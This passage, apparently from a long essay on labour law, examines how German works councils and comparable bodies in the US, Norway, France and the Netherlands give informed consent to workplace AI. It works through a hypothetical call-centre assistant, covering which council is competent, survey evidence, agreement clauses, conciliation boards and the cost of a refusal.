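If the company runs five call centres, each with its own council, and wants the same assistant in all of them, the Act provides for a central works council made up of delegates from the local councils. Under section 50, it deals with matters that concern several workplaces and that the local councils cannot settle separately. Section 58 applies the same rule to a corporate group, through a group works council made up of delegates.

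The central council has its own area of responsibility but no authority over the local councils, and management cannot choose whichever body it expects to be easier. A matter passes from the local councils to the central council only if there is a compelling need for a common solution, for example because the software runs on one central installation with the same settings everywhere. A wish for uniform rules, or the cost of negotiating five times, is not enough. If each site can switch call scoring on or off for itself, the local councils have a better claim to decide on it.

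A legal claim or an agreement can fail if the wrong body makes it. The nine council members in the headset case lost because the right belonged to the central council. In the Bundesarbeitsgericht's *Erteilung digitaler Entgeltabrechnungen* (2025), the judges accepted that employers can in principle deliver payslips through a password-protected online mailbox. But they sent the case back to the regional court because it was still unclear whether the group works council had been the right body to agree to the mailbox, and therefore whether the employer's agreement was valid.

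Moving the decision up to a central council also has advantages for employees. A central council can have a few members specialise in software, and its responsibility for company-wide matters covers workplaces that have no council. But its delegates know less about any one site. A delegate from a site that handles orders may not realise that agents at another site mostly handle complaints, where a tone score does the most damage.

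Whichever council is responsible, the council as a whole must consent. According to *German Labor Court Rulings Tighten Works Council and Hiring Procedures* (2026), the Federal Labour Court ruled in January 2026 that a works agreement is void if the chair signs it without a formal resolution of the council. This can apply even after the agreement has been in use for years. If the chair of the call centre's nine-member council signs without such a resolution, the call centre has no valid agreement.

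### The right to documents, early notice and an expert

A council with a valid mandate still has to understand what it is agreeing to. Under section 80, the employer must inform the council and give it the documents it needs. Covington notes that this duty lasts throughout an AI project and that the council can enforce it in court. For the call centre, the documents might include the vendor's technical description, a list of the data fields the software stores and the plan for who can see the scores.

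Section 90 sets an earlier deadline because it applies while the employer is still planning. If management tells the nine about the assistant after signing a three-year contract, it has told them too late for their suggestions to influence the purchase. The council can go to court over this too, but a court order cannot restore the time when management was still choosing between products.

The council may not be able to understand the documents on its own, so section 80(3) allows it to bring in an outside expert at the employer's expense. Normally the council has to show that it needs one, but the Works Council Modernisation Act of 2021 treats an expert as necessary whenever the council has to assess the introduction or use of AI. The two sides must still agree on the expert, the task and the fee.

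The right to an expert depends on whether a system counts as AI, but the monitoring clause applies either way. A council has a say over an attendance spreadsheet but has to justify the cost of an expert to examine it. If the vendor adds a feature that predicts absences, the council can argue that it no longer has to justify that cost. Employers who want to avoid the fee have a reason to call the feature statistics rather than AI.

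Article 26(7) of the EU's AI Act also requires employers to inform workers' representatives and the affected workers before they use a high-risk system in the workplace. Employers who fail to do so can be fined. Because the duty covers workers as well as their representatives, it reaches the majority of private-sector employees who have no works council. But employers only have to tell them that they will be subject to the system, which is much less than section 90 requires.

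The AI Act originally set this duty to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses, such as recruitment and staff evaluation, until December 2027 at the latest, so employers need to check which date applies to their system. The German rights apply regardless of that timetable.

### What works councils say they know

The best evidence on how these rights work in practice comes from the Weizenbaum Institute's telephone surveys, which covered 385 companies in 2024 and 440 in 2025, all with works councils. The interviewers spoke to a manager at each company, usually a board member or the head of the plant or of IT. They also interviewed a works council member, usually the chair, at 224 of the companies in 2024 and 233 in 2025.

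The sample leaves out companies with fewer than 50 employees and concentrates on manufacturing, energy and service sectors where AI seemed especially useful. About half of the companies were meant to have more than 250 staff. The results therefore describe the better-organised part of the German economy, and conditions elsewhere are probably worse.

In 2025, 35% of the works councils said that management involved them in planning new technologies, 53% in introducing the technologies and 44% in monitoring their use. These figures cover new technologies in general, not just AI, and hardly changed between the two years. Works councils do not introduce AI themselves, so Brenscheidt is wrong to report the 53% as the share of works councils "that introduce AI in the workplace".

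Roughly half of the works councils reported that management did not regularly involve them in planning, introduction or oversight. Their exclusion from planning is the most worrying, because section 90 of Germany's Works Constitution Act gives every one of these councils a right to be heard at that stage. Krzywdzinski and Wotschack call this the conflict-ridden world of co-determination, in which councils must repeatedly fight for rights they already have by law. They found it in every industry they studied, though somewhat less often in larger companies.

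The survey also asked the councils about AI specifically.

| Works councils' answers on AI | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Received enough information from management to understand the AI in use | 25% | 37% |
| Had enough opportunities for training | 42% | 57% |
| Used the right to a paid expert | 16% | 17% |
| Had taken no measures to build AI expertise | 70% | 51% |
| Disagreed with management about what counts as AI | 22% | 28% |
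| Had a works agreement specifically on AI | 4 companies | 31 companies |

The first two rows cover only companies that already used AI. Information and training improved in a single year, including among the 160 companies that took part in both surveys, so a change in the sample does not explain the improvement. Krzywdzinski and Wotschack suggest that public debate has made managers more forthcoming, and that the AI Act's training requirements may have helped. But fewer than four in ten councils said they had been told enough to understand systems that were already running.

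Only about one council in six had used its right to a paid expert by 2025, even though Parliament made the right easier to use in 2021. Some councils get advice in other ways, and 26% said they had used external consulting to build their expertise. But councils also reported that outside advice on introducing AI had become harder to get. The two researchers are unsure why, but suspect that too few consultants know specific applications as well as AI in general. More frequent disputes over what counts as AI may also be an obstacle, because the answer can decide who pays for the advice.

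The number of AI agreements rose from four to 31, and it also rose among the companies that took part twice, from two to twelve. Still, only about 13% of the councils interviewed in 2025 had such an agreement, while 62% of all the companies in the survey had AI in regular use. This gap does not prove that the rest broke the law, because some of the systems may need no consent and an older agreement on IT systems may cover others. However, an agreement written for office software in 2015 is unlikely to include rules for a program that ranks people.

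A council also needs information from the people it represents. In 2025, 45% of the councils had talked to employees about AI in connection with a specific software project, and 28% had raised it at company events. In the call centre, the agents know which calls the software will misjudge, but the nine council members will learn this only if they ask them.

### When the vendor discloses little

Sections 80 and 90 give works councils rights against the employer, who may not have the answers. Brenscheidt, who advises employers, admits that works councils depend on what management chooses to disclose and often get only a high-level description. He adds that many vendors keep the inner workings of their products secret, so even the employer may not understand how the software reaches its results.

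He recommends briefing the council on the technology before negotiating over any particular product. He writes that companies that do this report shorter negotiations, but he gives no figures. The advice is sensible because it gives council members time to learn without a deadline. He also expects councils to object less to black boxes, because they will have seen the documentation. That does not follow if the documentation omits what the council wants to know, such as how the score works.

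A strict standard, under which nobody can consent to a system whose workings are secret, would exclude almost every commercial language model. Full disclosure would not help much either, because the nine could do nothing with a file containing billions of numerical weights. A lenient standard, which an employer might favor, would treat consent as informed as long as the employer has handed over all the information it has. That would reward employers for asking vendors as few questions as possible.

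The council needs to know enough to judge the consequences for its voters. A patient can consent to an anaesthetic without understanding its chemistry, as long as she knows what it will do to her, how often it goes wrong and what the alternatives are. By the same standard, the council's nine members need to know what the software records about each agent, who can see it, which decisions the scores will affect, how often the scores are wrong and how an agent can challenge one.

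Management can answer most of these questions without the vendor's help, because they concern its own plans. For example, it can say whether scores will affect bonuses without revealing any trade secrets. If it cannot say, it has not finished planning, and the council should wait.

The error rate is harder to find out, but the two sides can measure it themselves. They could take 200 old calls, remove the agents' names and ask several experienced agents to rate them without seeing the software's scores. If the software marks down calls with elderly or angry customers that the agents consider well handled, the council has learned something it could not have learned from the vendor's brochure. The test doesn't require access to the model. Its results apply only to the version tested and the kinds of calls included, and 200 calls are too few to detect a problem that affects one agent in a hundred.

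The vendor holds other facts, such as what data it trained the model on, whether it will use the call centre's recordings for further training and when it plans to replace the model. The AI Act should help with high-risk systems. Article 13 requires their developers to give deployers instructions that cover the system's accuracy and known limitations and, where appropriate, how well it works for particular groups of people. The works council could ask to see those instructions. The call scoring would qualify as high-risk but the email drafting would not, so for the email drafting the council has only what the employer can obtain in its contract with the vendor.

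A patient asked to consent to an anaesthetic can rely on a regulator having already tested the drug, but most workplace software has had no such independent test, so the nine have to do part of the regulator's job as well as their own. The standards above company level that Klengel calls for would be most useful here, since it is wasteful for hundreds of works councils to investigate the same product separately, each with its own expert and incomplete manual.

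### Signs of uninformed consent

An outsider cannot see what council members understood when they signed, but can look for warning signs in the circumstances of the agreement. None of the following signs is conclusive alone. For instance, a council may not need an expert for a simple tool, and an experienced council can learn a lot from a short document. But several signs together are good reason to doubt that the consent means much.

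- The council first heard of the system after management had signed the contract or started the rollout.
- It received sales material or a general description, but no list of the data that the software stores and no account of who can see them.
- Council members cannot explain to a colleague which decisions the system's output will influence.
- Nobody tested the system on the workplace's own cases, and the only accuracy figure comes from the vendor.
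- The council wanted an expert, but the two sides were still arguing about the fee, or about whether the product was AI, when it signed.
- The employer answered important questions with "the vendor does not disclose that", and the agreement contains nothing to make up for the missing answer.
- The council did not talk to the people who would work with the system.
- The chair signed without a resolution, or the members voted on a text that they had received the same day.

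Ignorance can just as easily lead to an unjustified refusal. If the nine do not know what the drafting assistant records, the cautious choice is to assume the worst and say no, even if the logs contain nothing about individual agents. An employer that wants quick agreement on a harmless tool therefore has good reason to disclose more than the law requires.

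## Negotiating the terms of consent

A works council that understands a system can set conditions on its use as well as accept or refuse it. The nine council members at the call centre could approve the assistant on condition that management not use it for certain purposes. A works agreement on AI consists largely of such conditions, each meant to prevent a particular harm.

### What the usual clauses are for

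A purpose clause limits what the employer may do with the system. Without one, management could buy call scoring to train agents and later use it to decide whom to dismiss. Brenscheidt advises employers to define the scope by function and level of risk, not by product name, because he expects companies to replace individual tools within 18 months. This helps the council too, since a clause about one version of a product gives little protection once the vendor releases the next. But the function has to be narrow, because "improving service quality" would cover almost anything management might do with a score.

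Another common clause forbids the employer to judge individuals by what the system records or produces. Brenscheidt says this is often the council's deepest concern, and that employers can usually accept it without hampering legitimate operations. That is plausible for the email drafting, where management doesn't need the logs to run the service. It is less plausible for call scoring, because ranking agents is one of the product's main purposes, so the hardest bargaining will probably be about call scoring.

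A ban of this kind does not bind the courts. In June 2023 the Federal Labour Court held, in the case of a dismissed foundry worker, that an employer and works council have no power to stop a court from considering evidence. If management dismisses an agent for misconduct and submits logs that the agreement barred it from using, the judge may still consider them.

Limits on storage and access matter more than they seem to, because nobody can produce a log that the system deleted after 30 days. One bad call proves little, but a supervisor who wants to get rid of an agent could find plenty of bad days in two years of scores. Access matters because a trainer can use the scores to help an agent improve, while a team leader who sees them also decides her shifts.

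Agreements can require human review of decisions about people. Brenscheidt considers it unworkable to promise that a human will review every decision, and adds that works councils know this. He would instead list the decisions that need review, such as rejecting a job applicant, rating performance, dismissing someone or assessing the tone of a message, which software can misjudge when colleagues are being sarcastic. For performance ratings, he suggests that managers document their reasons whenever they accept the AI's suggestion unchanged. This is a clever rule, because agreeing becomes the easier option if managers have to explain themselves only when they disagree with the software.

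The union-linked Hans Böckler Foundation's *Der mitbestimmte Algorithmus* distinguishes technology that assists people from technology they delegate tasks to. The distinction helps in deciding where review is needed, but which category a tool falls into depends on working conditions as well as software. A tool that drafts emails assists a worker who has three minutes to check each draft, but a worker who has only 20 seconds has in practice delegated the email to it. A review clause should therefore specify how much time the reviewer gets.

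Bias tests are meant to catch scores that are systematically unfair to a group, such as agents with a regional accent. Brenscheidt recommends agreeing in advance on the test method, the result that triggers action and the remedy. The trigger is most worth negotiating because, without one, management can call a four-point gap between two groups of agents acceptable, the council can call it discrimination, and the scoring continues during the dispute.

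Training clauses protect employees from being blamed for mistakes with a tool nobody taught them to use. Job protection lets them cooperate without fearing that they are helping to eliminate their own jobs. Audit rights let the council check whether management is keeping its other promises. A record of who opened which scores is more useful for this than access to the model, because most breaches would involve how people use the output.

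Employers and councils have no standard template for these agreements. Brenscheidt warns employers that each agreement will influence the next, and that if several departments negotiate separately, the council will hold the whole company to the strictest promise any of them made. He proposes a framework agreement, a single works agreement that covers a whole class of systems, with a short addition for each system.

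### A draft for the call centre

The table outlines an agreement that management and the nine might reach. The figures are invented and only illustrate how specific the terms need to be.

| Subject | Agreed term |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Agents may use the assistant to look up answers, summarise calls and draft emails. A trainer may use call scores to coach the agent concerned. Any other use needs a new agreement. |
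| Judging individuals | Management switches off the ranking. It may not use scores or logs for appraisals, bonuses, shifts, warnings or redundancies. |
| Tone | The software does not score agents' tone of voice. |
| Storage | The system deletes scores after 30 days and logs after 90. |
| Access | Only the agent and one named trainer can see her scores. To trace an error, a manager may open a log together with a council member. |
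| Human review | The agent checks every email before sending it. A colleague also checks any email that states a cancellation deadline or a charge. Management allows time for both checks when it sets targets. |
| Testing | Before the launch and every six months, experienced agents rate 200 calls without seeing the scores. If the software rates calls from elderly or angry customers more than five points out of 100 below the agents' ratings, management stops the scoring until the vendor has fixed it. |
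| Training | Each agent gets eight paid hours before using the assistant. Targets do not rise in the first three months. |
| Jobs | Management makes nobody redundant because of the assistant before the end of 2028. |
| Audits | Two council members may inspect the settings and the access record at any time. Management signs only with a vendor that permits this. |
| Expiry | Permission to score calls ends after 12 months unless both sides renew it. |

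Management loses the ranking but keeps a coaching tool. The council accepts that software will analyse every call, which some agents will dislike however short the storage period. If management decides that coaching alone doesn't justify the scoring, it may drop the scoring and keep the drafting.

An end date alone may not stop the scoring. Under section 77 of the Works Constitution Act, the terms of an agreement on a co-determined matter continue to apply after it ends, until another agreement replaces them. The two sides would have to expressly exclude this after-effect, and they must also specify in the agreement which software updates need fresh consent.

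The job guarantee also differs from the limits on data because the council cannot enforce it. The council will get the guarantee only if management wants the assistant enough to offer it.

### What explains the terms a council gets

IG Metall, the metalworkers' union that wants more power for works councils, is also an employer with 2,500 staff and a central works council. Neue Narrative's *Wie die IG Metall KI-Nutzung eingeführt hat, ohne die Belegschaft zu verunsichern* describes how the union reached an agreement on AI. Many employees were already using ChatGPT when, in March 2023, the data protection department advised them not to give it personal data. Agnieszka Payerl, a trainer in the personnel department, then began offering three-and-a-half-hour workshops, which 230 people attended within six months. She thought it was too early for an agreement because nobody yet knew where the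 union could use AI.

During the negotiations, the central works council feared that any working time saved would lead to dismissals, and some of its members wanted the agreement to cover every eventuality. Payerl argued that both sides still knew too little for that, and the first agreement set only a rough framework. Under it, staff need not fear that the union will monitor them through their use of AI, or that they will lose their jobs by handing tasks over to AI. Microsoft's Copilot is the only assistant allowed, and its use is subject to the same rules as the data the union already stores in Microsoft's cloud.

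A union is an unusually sympathetic employer, and this account relies heavily on Payerl, who sat on the employer's side. Still, the two sides settled the issues in a sensible order. A council can demand that nobody lose their job or be monitored because of a language model without knowing how the model works. Writing a good rule on testing or human review takes some experience, so the council can add one later.

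*Building Worker Voice and Power in AI Decisions* (*Work and Occupations*, 2026) compares works councils' attempts to influence AI tools at three German information and communications technology companies, and investigates the conditions those attempts depend on. Because the companies are all subject to German law, any differences in the terms their councils obtain must have other causes, such as the councils' expertise, their support among staff or their relations with management.

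An earlier study, *Negotiating limits on algorithmic management in digitalised services* (Doellgast, Wagner and O'Brady, 2023), compared contact centres at two similar telecommunications companies in Germany and Norway. At both companies, worker representatives used their collective rights to protect employees' privacy against algorithmic monitoring, although those rights differ between the two countries. Two cases cannot show how much each right contributed, but they suggest that bodies other than German works councils can win such limits.

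### Kaiser Permanente: a voice in American hospitals

In the United States, unions have to win such limits by contract. The Alliance of Health Care Unions represents about 62,000 of the more than 240,000 employees of Kaiser Permanente, a not-for-profit health insurer that also runs hospitals and clinics. Kochan, Kelly and Minster observed the talks in which the two sides reached an agreement on AI (*Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI*, 2026). Seventeen union representatives and 17 managers met six times between May and August 2025, for two or three days each time.

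Unions and managers disagreed most about when workers should become involved. The unions wanted to take part from the "inception" of a project, when somebody defines the problem the technology should solve. Managers replied that decisions on technology were often confidential and that many parts of the organisation made them. One manager warned that promising involvement from inception would lead to many grievances, because it is hard to say when a project begins. The unions also asked repeatedly for a list of the AI tools already in use, but managers said that compiling one might not be feasible.

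The result was *AI and Technology* (2025), an agreement between Kaiser Permanente and the Alliance of Health Care Unions. Under it, the employer "will inform the union" of any new AI technology for monitoring productivity or performance. A task force of five union and five management members will discuss planned systems that affect at least two of Kaiser's regional markets and make recommendations. It may take up topics including hiring, performance evaluation and disciplinary action. Neither provision requires the unions' consent. Kaiser only has to inform them about monitoring technology, for which a German employer would need agreement, and management can overrule their views on other systems.

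The procedures don't fully carry out the introductory principles. The principles call for human evaluation and the ability to intervene "as appropriate", but don't specify who decides what is appropriate. Kochan and colleagues acknowledge that this part sets no clear, enforceable limits. The strongest job protection comes from an older agreement, still in force, that protects employees against layoffs when Kaiser restructures or introduces new technology.

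Having a voice can still be useful if the right people hear it. Under the agreement, the task force is meant to include senior executives with experience in technology, and more than 3,500 existing teams of front-line staff and managers are supposed to propose uses for AI. Kochan and colleagues call the agreement a landmark. They know it well but are not detached from it, because Kochan had presented both sides with his own framework for involving workers before the talks, and both sides could comment on a draft of the report. It is not yet known whether the agreement will change any system.

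MIT Sloan's *What employers can learn from Kaiser Permanente’s AI labor deal* presents as a finding that front-line workers were more receptive to AI when union representatives they knew reassured them. In the report itself, this is an argument that union negotiators made and managers seemed to accept. If it is true, having a voice but no power to stop a system carries an added risk, because representatives who reassure their colleagues about the system lend it their credibility and get little in return.

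The talks on pay went much worse. The unions struck for five days in October 2025, and one of them struck for four more weeks early in 2026. Kaiser then gave up national bargaining and negotiated with each local union separately. Kaiser's employees were told in April 2026 that union members had ratified 52 local agreements (Holmes and Peasnall, 2026, *Alliance union agreements ratified*). The two sides attached the AI terms to all the local contracts. Disputes about notice of monitoring can be pursued only under those contracts, so a union's options if Kaiser fails to notify it may depend on its local procedure.

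### Consent to digital replicas

Actors have won something closer to a consent requirement. After its 2023 strike, SAG-AFTRA, the American union of screen actors and other performers, negotiated rules on digital replicas, which are computer-generated copies of a performer's voice or likeness. Under that year's film and television contract, which ran until the end of June 2026, a producer who wanted an actor to help create a replica normally had to give 48 hours' notice. The producer also needed the actor's consent, based on a reasonably specific description of the intended use, and had to get consent again to use the replica in another film.

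The actors' consent was real because no panel could override a refusal, but each actor gave it alone. A star can refuse a scan and keep the part, while an unknown actor may fear that the producer will cast someone else. European privacy regulators distrust employees' individual consent for the same reason. The union's contract reduced the problem by setting minimum terms for everyone, but it left the decision to individual actors, who had the least bargaining power.

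The same contract had a weaker rule for synthetic performers, which are AI-generated characters that audiences would not recognise as any particular actor. Before using one in place of a human performer, a producer had to notify the union and give it a chance to bargain, but did not need its agreement. The contract thus required actors' consent for copies of themselves but not for characters that could replace them altogether. German law similarly gives workers more say over monitoring than over job loss.

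### Norway's national agreement

On 2 October 2026 the Norwegian government signed an agreement on AI at work with eight employers' and employees' organisations. *Tripartite “superpower” to help roll out AI in Norwegian working life* (Bevanger, 2026) describes it as the first national agreement of its kind in the world. The agreement runs until the end of 2029 and commits the parties to work together on productivity, skills, the prevention of harm to working conditions and the sharing of experience, according to Xinhua's *Norway reaches agreement with labor, employer groups on workplace AI use* (2026). A coordination group that includes the signatories, state agencies and research institutions will follow it up, as Digi.no's *Ny arbeidslivsavtale om KI* (2026) reports.

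Norway's AI agreement offers a voice at the national level but no new right to refuse a system. Before the signing, Teknisk Ukeblad's *Regjeringen og arbeidslivet inngår KI-avtale* called it an *intensjonsavtale*, a letter of intent. Employers are to introduce AI in line with the Working Environment Act and existing arrangements for employee participation, so a Norwegian call-centre agent has no more power over call scoring than she had before the agreement. When a reporter asked how the agreement would protect the occupations most exposed to AI, Henriette Jevnaker, deputy leader of the trade union confederation LO, said it was too early to name concrete measures (Håbrekke 2026, *Spillereglene i norsk arbeidsliv må gjelde for tek-gigantene òg*).

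Relying on existing arrangements works only if employers follow them. In a June 2026 survey by Akademikerne, a federation of professional associations and a signatory to the agreement, one in four people with higher education said that union representatives were not involved when their workplace introduced AI. The coordination group could usefully investigate why, but Norwegian employees will gain more if its findings lead to better enforcement than to another statement of principles.

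### What a works agreement cannot permit

Even a works council with a real power of consent cannot agree to terms that breach data protection law. On 19 December 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in case C-65/23 that works agreements on employees' data must comply with the general rules of the GDPR. *CJEU Ruling On Works Agreements* (2025), an analysis by the German law firm SKW Schwarz, names three articles in particular. Article 5 sets out principles such as necessity and purpose limitation, Article 6 requires a legal ground for any processing, and Article 9 restricts the use of sensitive data, such as health data.

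The case arose when an employer transferred staff data to its parent company's system to test the personnel software Workday. The works agreement allowed the employer to transfer details such as names and work email addresses, but it also sent salaries, home addresses and tax numbers. An employee sued, and in May 2025 the Federal Labour Court awarded him €200 in damages for the loss of control over his data.

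German employers had often treated a works agreement as a legal ground in itself for processing personal data. SKW Schwarz concludes that they effectively can no longer do so. An agreement can specify how an employer will apply one of the GDPR's grounds, but it can't replace that ground. Suppose the council agrees to let the call centre record everything said at the agents' desks, including between calls, in return for higher pay. If the recording isn't necessary for a legitimate purpose, it remains unlawful, however well the council negotiated. Courts can review the whole agreement, including whether the processing is necessary.

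An unlawful clause continues to do harm until someone challenges it, so the law firm is too optimistic when it infers that works councils run no risk of undermining employees' rights. Neither management nor the council has much reason to challenge the clause, since management wanted it and the council would be admitting a mistake. The problem is more likely to come to light when an employee sues or complains to a data protection authority. An outsider could spot it earlier if the agreement cites the council's consent as the only reason the processing is lawful, or permits a use of data without explaining why the employer needs it.

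### Traded and bought consent

A lawful agreement can still be a poor one if the council consented in exchange for an unrelated concession. For example, the council might accept the ranking of agents because management promises to keep the staff canteen open. To an outsider, this would look like informed consent to the ranking.

Trading is not always wrong. The agents elected the council to weigh their interests, and many of them might prefer three extra days of holiday to stricter rules on email logs. The job guarantee in the draft is also a trade, since the council could not have enforced it. But the guarantee compensates people for a risk the assistant creates for them. The canteen deal benefits everyone who eats there, while the ranking harms the agents who get the most difficult callers. Those agents may be a minority, and the council can be re-elected without their votes.

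Such a trade usually leaves evidence. The council's objections to the ranking may disappear from its minutes although the ranking has not changed, and the two sides may sign an agreement on another subject in the same week. Conversely, a council may hold up a harmless tool to gain something unrelated. Management can check for this by asking which change to the tool would satisfy the council. If the council cannot name one, its objection probably has little to do with the tool. Publishing linked agreements together would let the agents judge the exchange for themselves. Kaiser and its unions made a trade more difficult by settling the AI terms in a separate group before the dispute over pay reached its peak.

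When consent is bought, the representatives benefit personally. The best-known German example is unrelated to AI and came to light at the carmaker Volkswagen in 2005. Over about ten years, the company had paid Klaus Volkert, the head of its works council, almost €2 million in special bonuses. It had also paid for pleasure trips and prostitutes for council members. Peter Hartz, the personnel director who approved the bonuses, received a two-year suspended sentence and a fine in 2007. A court sentenced Volkert to two years and nine months in prison in 2008.

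The Works Constitution Act makes it a crime to favour council members because of their office. Prosecutors don't have to prove that a favour bought a particular vote. This is sensible, because a manager who pays for general goodwill may never need to ask for anything specific. For the same reason, the text of an agreement will seldom reveal such favours. Auditors are more likely to find them in the accounts, for example in expenses without proper receipts or in a council member's pay that has risen far above that of colleagues who started in similar jobs.

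## What happens when the affected group refuses

If the nine council members at the call centre reject the ranking and management will not give it up, the scoring stays off. Either side can then call the conciliation board, so a refusal in Germany delays deployment and moves the decision to a panel with a neutral chair. The effect of a refusal depends on how quickly that panel meets, who pays for it and what it may order.

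### The conciliation board

Most companies set up a conciliation board only when a dispute arises, although section 76 of the Works Constitution Act also allows a standing one. The two sides jointly choose a chair, usually a serving or retired labour judge. Each side also appoints its own members, who may be managers, employees, union officials or lawyers, and nobody expects them to be neutral.

If a council stalls by rejecting every chair management suggests, the law lets the labour court appoint the chair and fix the number of members. One judge decides, normally within two weeks of the application and at most within four. The judge may reject the application only if the board obviously has no jurisdiction, so a dispute over whether the monitoring clause covers the software rarely causes delay at this stage. The losing side can appeal once, within two weeks. If one side appoints no members,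 or its members stay away, the chair and the remaining members decide without them.

The board must start work without delay, but the Act sets no deadline for its ruling. The chair abstains from the first vote. Because each side has the same number of members, that vote ends in a tie unless someone has changed their mind. After a tie, the members discuss the matter again and hold a second vote, in which the chair also votes.

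Both sides know from the first meeting that the chair may decide the matter, so extreme positions are risky. If management insists on ranking everyone and tying bonuses to the result, while the council offers to accept scores used only for coaching, the chair may well favor the council's draft. Many disputes therefore end in an agreement at the board, without a ruling.

If the board does rule, it must weigh the business's interests against the employees', and it can write terms that neither side proposed. The chair has to sign the decision and send it to both sides, but the Act does not require written reasons, so a council that loses may never receive any. A refusal still forces management to argue for the ranking in front of an outsider.

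Under section 76a, the employer pays all the costs, because works councils have no funds of their own and may not collect contributions from employees. Members from inside the company receive only their normal wages, but the chair and any outside members receive a fee. The government has never issued a fee scale, so the chair negotiates a fee with the employer. The labour courts accept 70% of the chair's fee as reasonable for an outside member.

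Either side can challenge the ruling in the labour court. A complaint that the board exceeded its discretion must reach the court within two weeks, but a complaint that the ruling breaks the law has no such deadline. Judges do not consider whether they would have balanced the two sides' interests differently. The ruling normally applies while the case continues.

In April 2017 the Federal Labour Court struck down a board ruling that had allowed an insurer to record and evaluate the individual work steps of its claims staff throughout the working day. The judges found that this seriously interfered with the employees' personality rights and that the insurer's interests did not justify it. A board ruling that let the call centre score every call and rank all 400 agents could fail for the same reason, so even a chair who sympathises with management has a reason to cut the ranking back.

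### If management switches the system on anyway

If management starts the scoring without waiting for the conciliation board, the works council can ask the labour court to order it to stop. Until May 1994, the council had to show a gross breach of Germany's Works Constitution Act. The Federal Labour Court then changed its position and accepted that a council can demand an end to any measure that bypasses its rights under section 87.

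An ordinary court case can take longer than the board's proceedings, so councils usually also apply for a temporary injunction. They have to show that they probably have a right to co-determination and that the matter is urgent. Regional courts differ in how much urgency they require. In the Hamburg case about ChatGPT, the works council did not meet the first requirement, because the court found that the company had not infringed any co-determination right. The call centre's council would have a much better chance, since software that ranks agents by name can clearly be used to monitor them.

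An employer who ignores such an order risks a fine of up to €10,000 for each breach. That is a small sum for a large company, but the court can impose it repeatedly. In principle, an agent may also disobey an instruction issued without the council's required agreement, although few people on temporary contracts would want to risk it.

The Federal Labour Court requires employers to obtain agreement under section 87 even when a decision is urgent, so an expiring vendor discount would not excuse them. It leaves room for an exception only in emergencies such as a fire or a flood.

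### The call centre's refusal, week by week

The following timeline is invented, but it fits the legal deadlines.

| Week | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | Management gives the nine the documents on email drafting, call summaries and scoring. |
| 10 | The two sides sign an agreement on drafting and summaries, which go live. Talks on the scoring fail because management insists on the ranking. |
| 11 | The council rejects management's candidate for the chair, and management applies to the labour court. |
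| 14 | The judge appoints a retired labour judge and sets two members for each side. |
| 20 | The board meets for the first time. The chair asks for a test of the software on 200 old calls. |
| 24 | The test shows that the software marks down calls from elderly customers. Management offers to drop the link to bonuses but wants to keep the ranking. |
| 28 | The first vote is a tie. In the second, the chair sides with the council's members, and the board allows scores for coaching but forbids the ranking. |
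| 30 | The deadline for challenging the board's use of its discretion passes. |

Management can start the scoring in week 28, 18 weeks after the talks failed, but without the ranking. The council has to accept software that analyses every call. If the chair had found management's last offer more reasonable, management would have been able to rank the agents, though without bonuses, and the nine could only have gone to court.

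Suppose the chair charges €4,000 a day for three meetings and one day of preparation, or €16,000 in all. The two outside members, one for each side, cost €11,200 each, and the test costs €8,000. The total is €46,400, or €116 per agent.

The delay could easily cost more than the fees. If management expects the scoring to save €20,000 a month, 18 weeks without it cost about €83,000. Including the fees, going to the board then costs management roughly €129,000, even if it wins on every point. In week 10 it would do better to offer the council any concession that would end the dispute for less. The council cannot count on the chair's vote, so its bargaining power comes largely from this potential loss.

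The cost of each week of the dispute depends on what the dispute covers. The two sides signed a separate agreement for the drafting, which kept a useful tool out of the dispute. Each week would have cost more if management had insisted on a single agreement for the whole product, or if the council had withheld consent to the drafting to win concessions on the ranking. That would have given the council more bargaining power, but it would also have kept the tool from agents who might have liked it.

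The council pays none of the fees, which could tempt it to refuse too often. But its members have to prepare for the meetings and explain the delay to their voters. A council that takes every program to the board will also find management less willing to give it anything voluntarily, such as the job guarantee in the draft agreement.

### France and the Netherlands

In France, management can deploy an AI system even if the works committee gives a negative opinion. The committee has one month to give its opinion, or two if it appoints an expert. If it misses the deadline, the Labour Code counts its silence as a negative opinion. French judges have suspended AI tools at several companies, but only because management had not consulted properly.

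If the call centre were in France, management could hear the committee's objections for two months and then start the ranking unchanged. The right to be consulted helps most when an employer skips the procedure. If the employer follows it and plans for the two months, it loses hardly any time, and a judge has no reason to suspend the ranking, however strongly the committee objects.

The Dutch rule is closer to the German one. Under article 27 of the Works Councils Act, employers need the works council's consent to rules on employees' personal data and on systems that are "aimed at or suitable for" monitoring attendance, behaviour or performance. The Dutch statute therefore explicitly covers systems that can be used for monitoring, a test that German judges had to develop from a narrower text. The employer must submit the plan in writing, with the reasons for it and its likely consequences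 for staff, and discuss it with the council at least once.

If the council refuses, the employer can ask a local judge for permission to proceed. The judge may grant it only if the refusal is unreasonable or if compelling organisational, economic or social reasons require the plan. If the employer acts without consent or permission, the council can declare the decision void in writing. It must do so within one month of learning of the decision or noticing that the employer is carrying it out. It can then ask the judge to order the employer to stop.

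A Dutch judge has a narrower task than a German board, which looks for terms that both sides can work with. The judge examines whether the council had good enough reasons to refuse. At the call centre, evidence that the software gives lower scores to calls from elderly customers would probably make the refusal reasonable, and management would have to come back with a better plan. A council that simply disliked the scoring would have a weaker case. The Dutch rule therefore gives councils a reason to justify their refusals well, and employers a reason to address those objections before going to court. Its drawback is that a judge who grants permission does not normally add the safeguards that a board would write into a compromise, so if a council refuses a plan that needed only two changes, the plan may go ahead without either.

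### Refusals backed by a contract

Where no law requires consent, a union can negotiate a similar duty into its contract and enforce it through an arbitrator. Journalists at the American news outlet Politico did this in 2024. Their contract requires the company to give 60 days' notice of AI tools that would substantially affect their work and to bargain over them. It also requires human oversight and journalistic standards when AI is used for newsgathering. This falls short of consent, since Politico could still introduce a tool after bargaining in good faith.

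The union complained about two products. One published AI-written live summaries of political events, including the Democratic convention in August 2024. The other let paying subscribers generate policy reports from Politico's archive. Politico had introduced both without the notice and bargaining the union considered necessary. The union also said both products made errors no editor would have let through.

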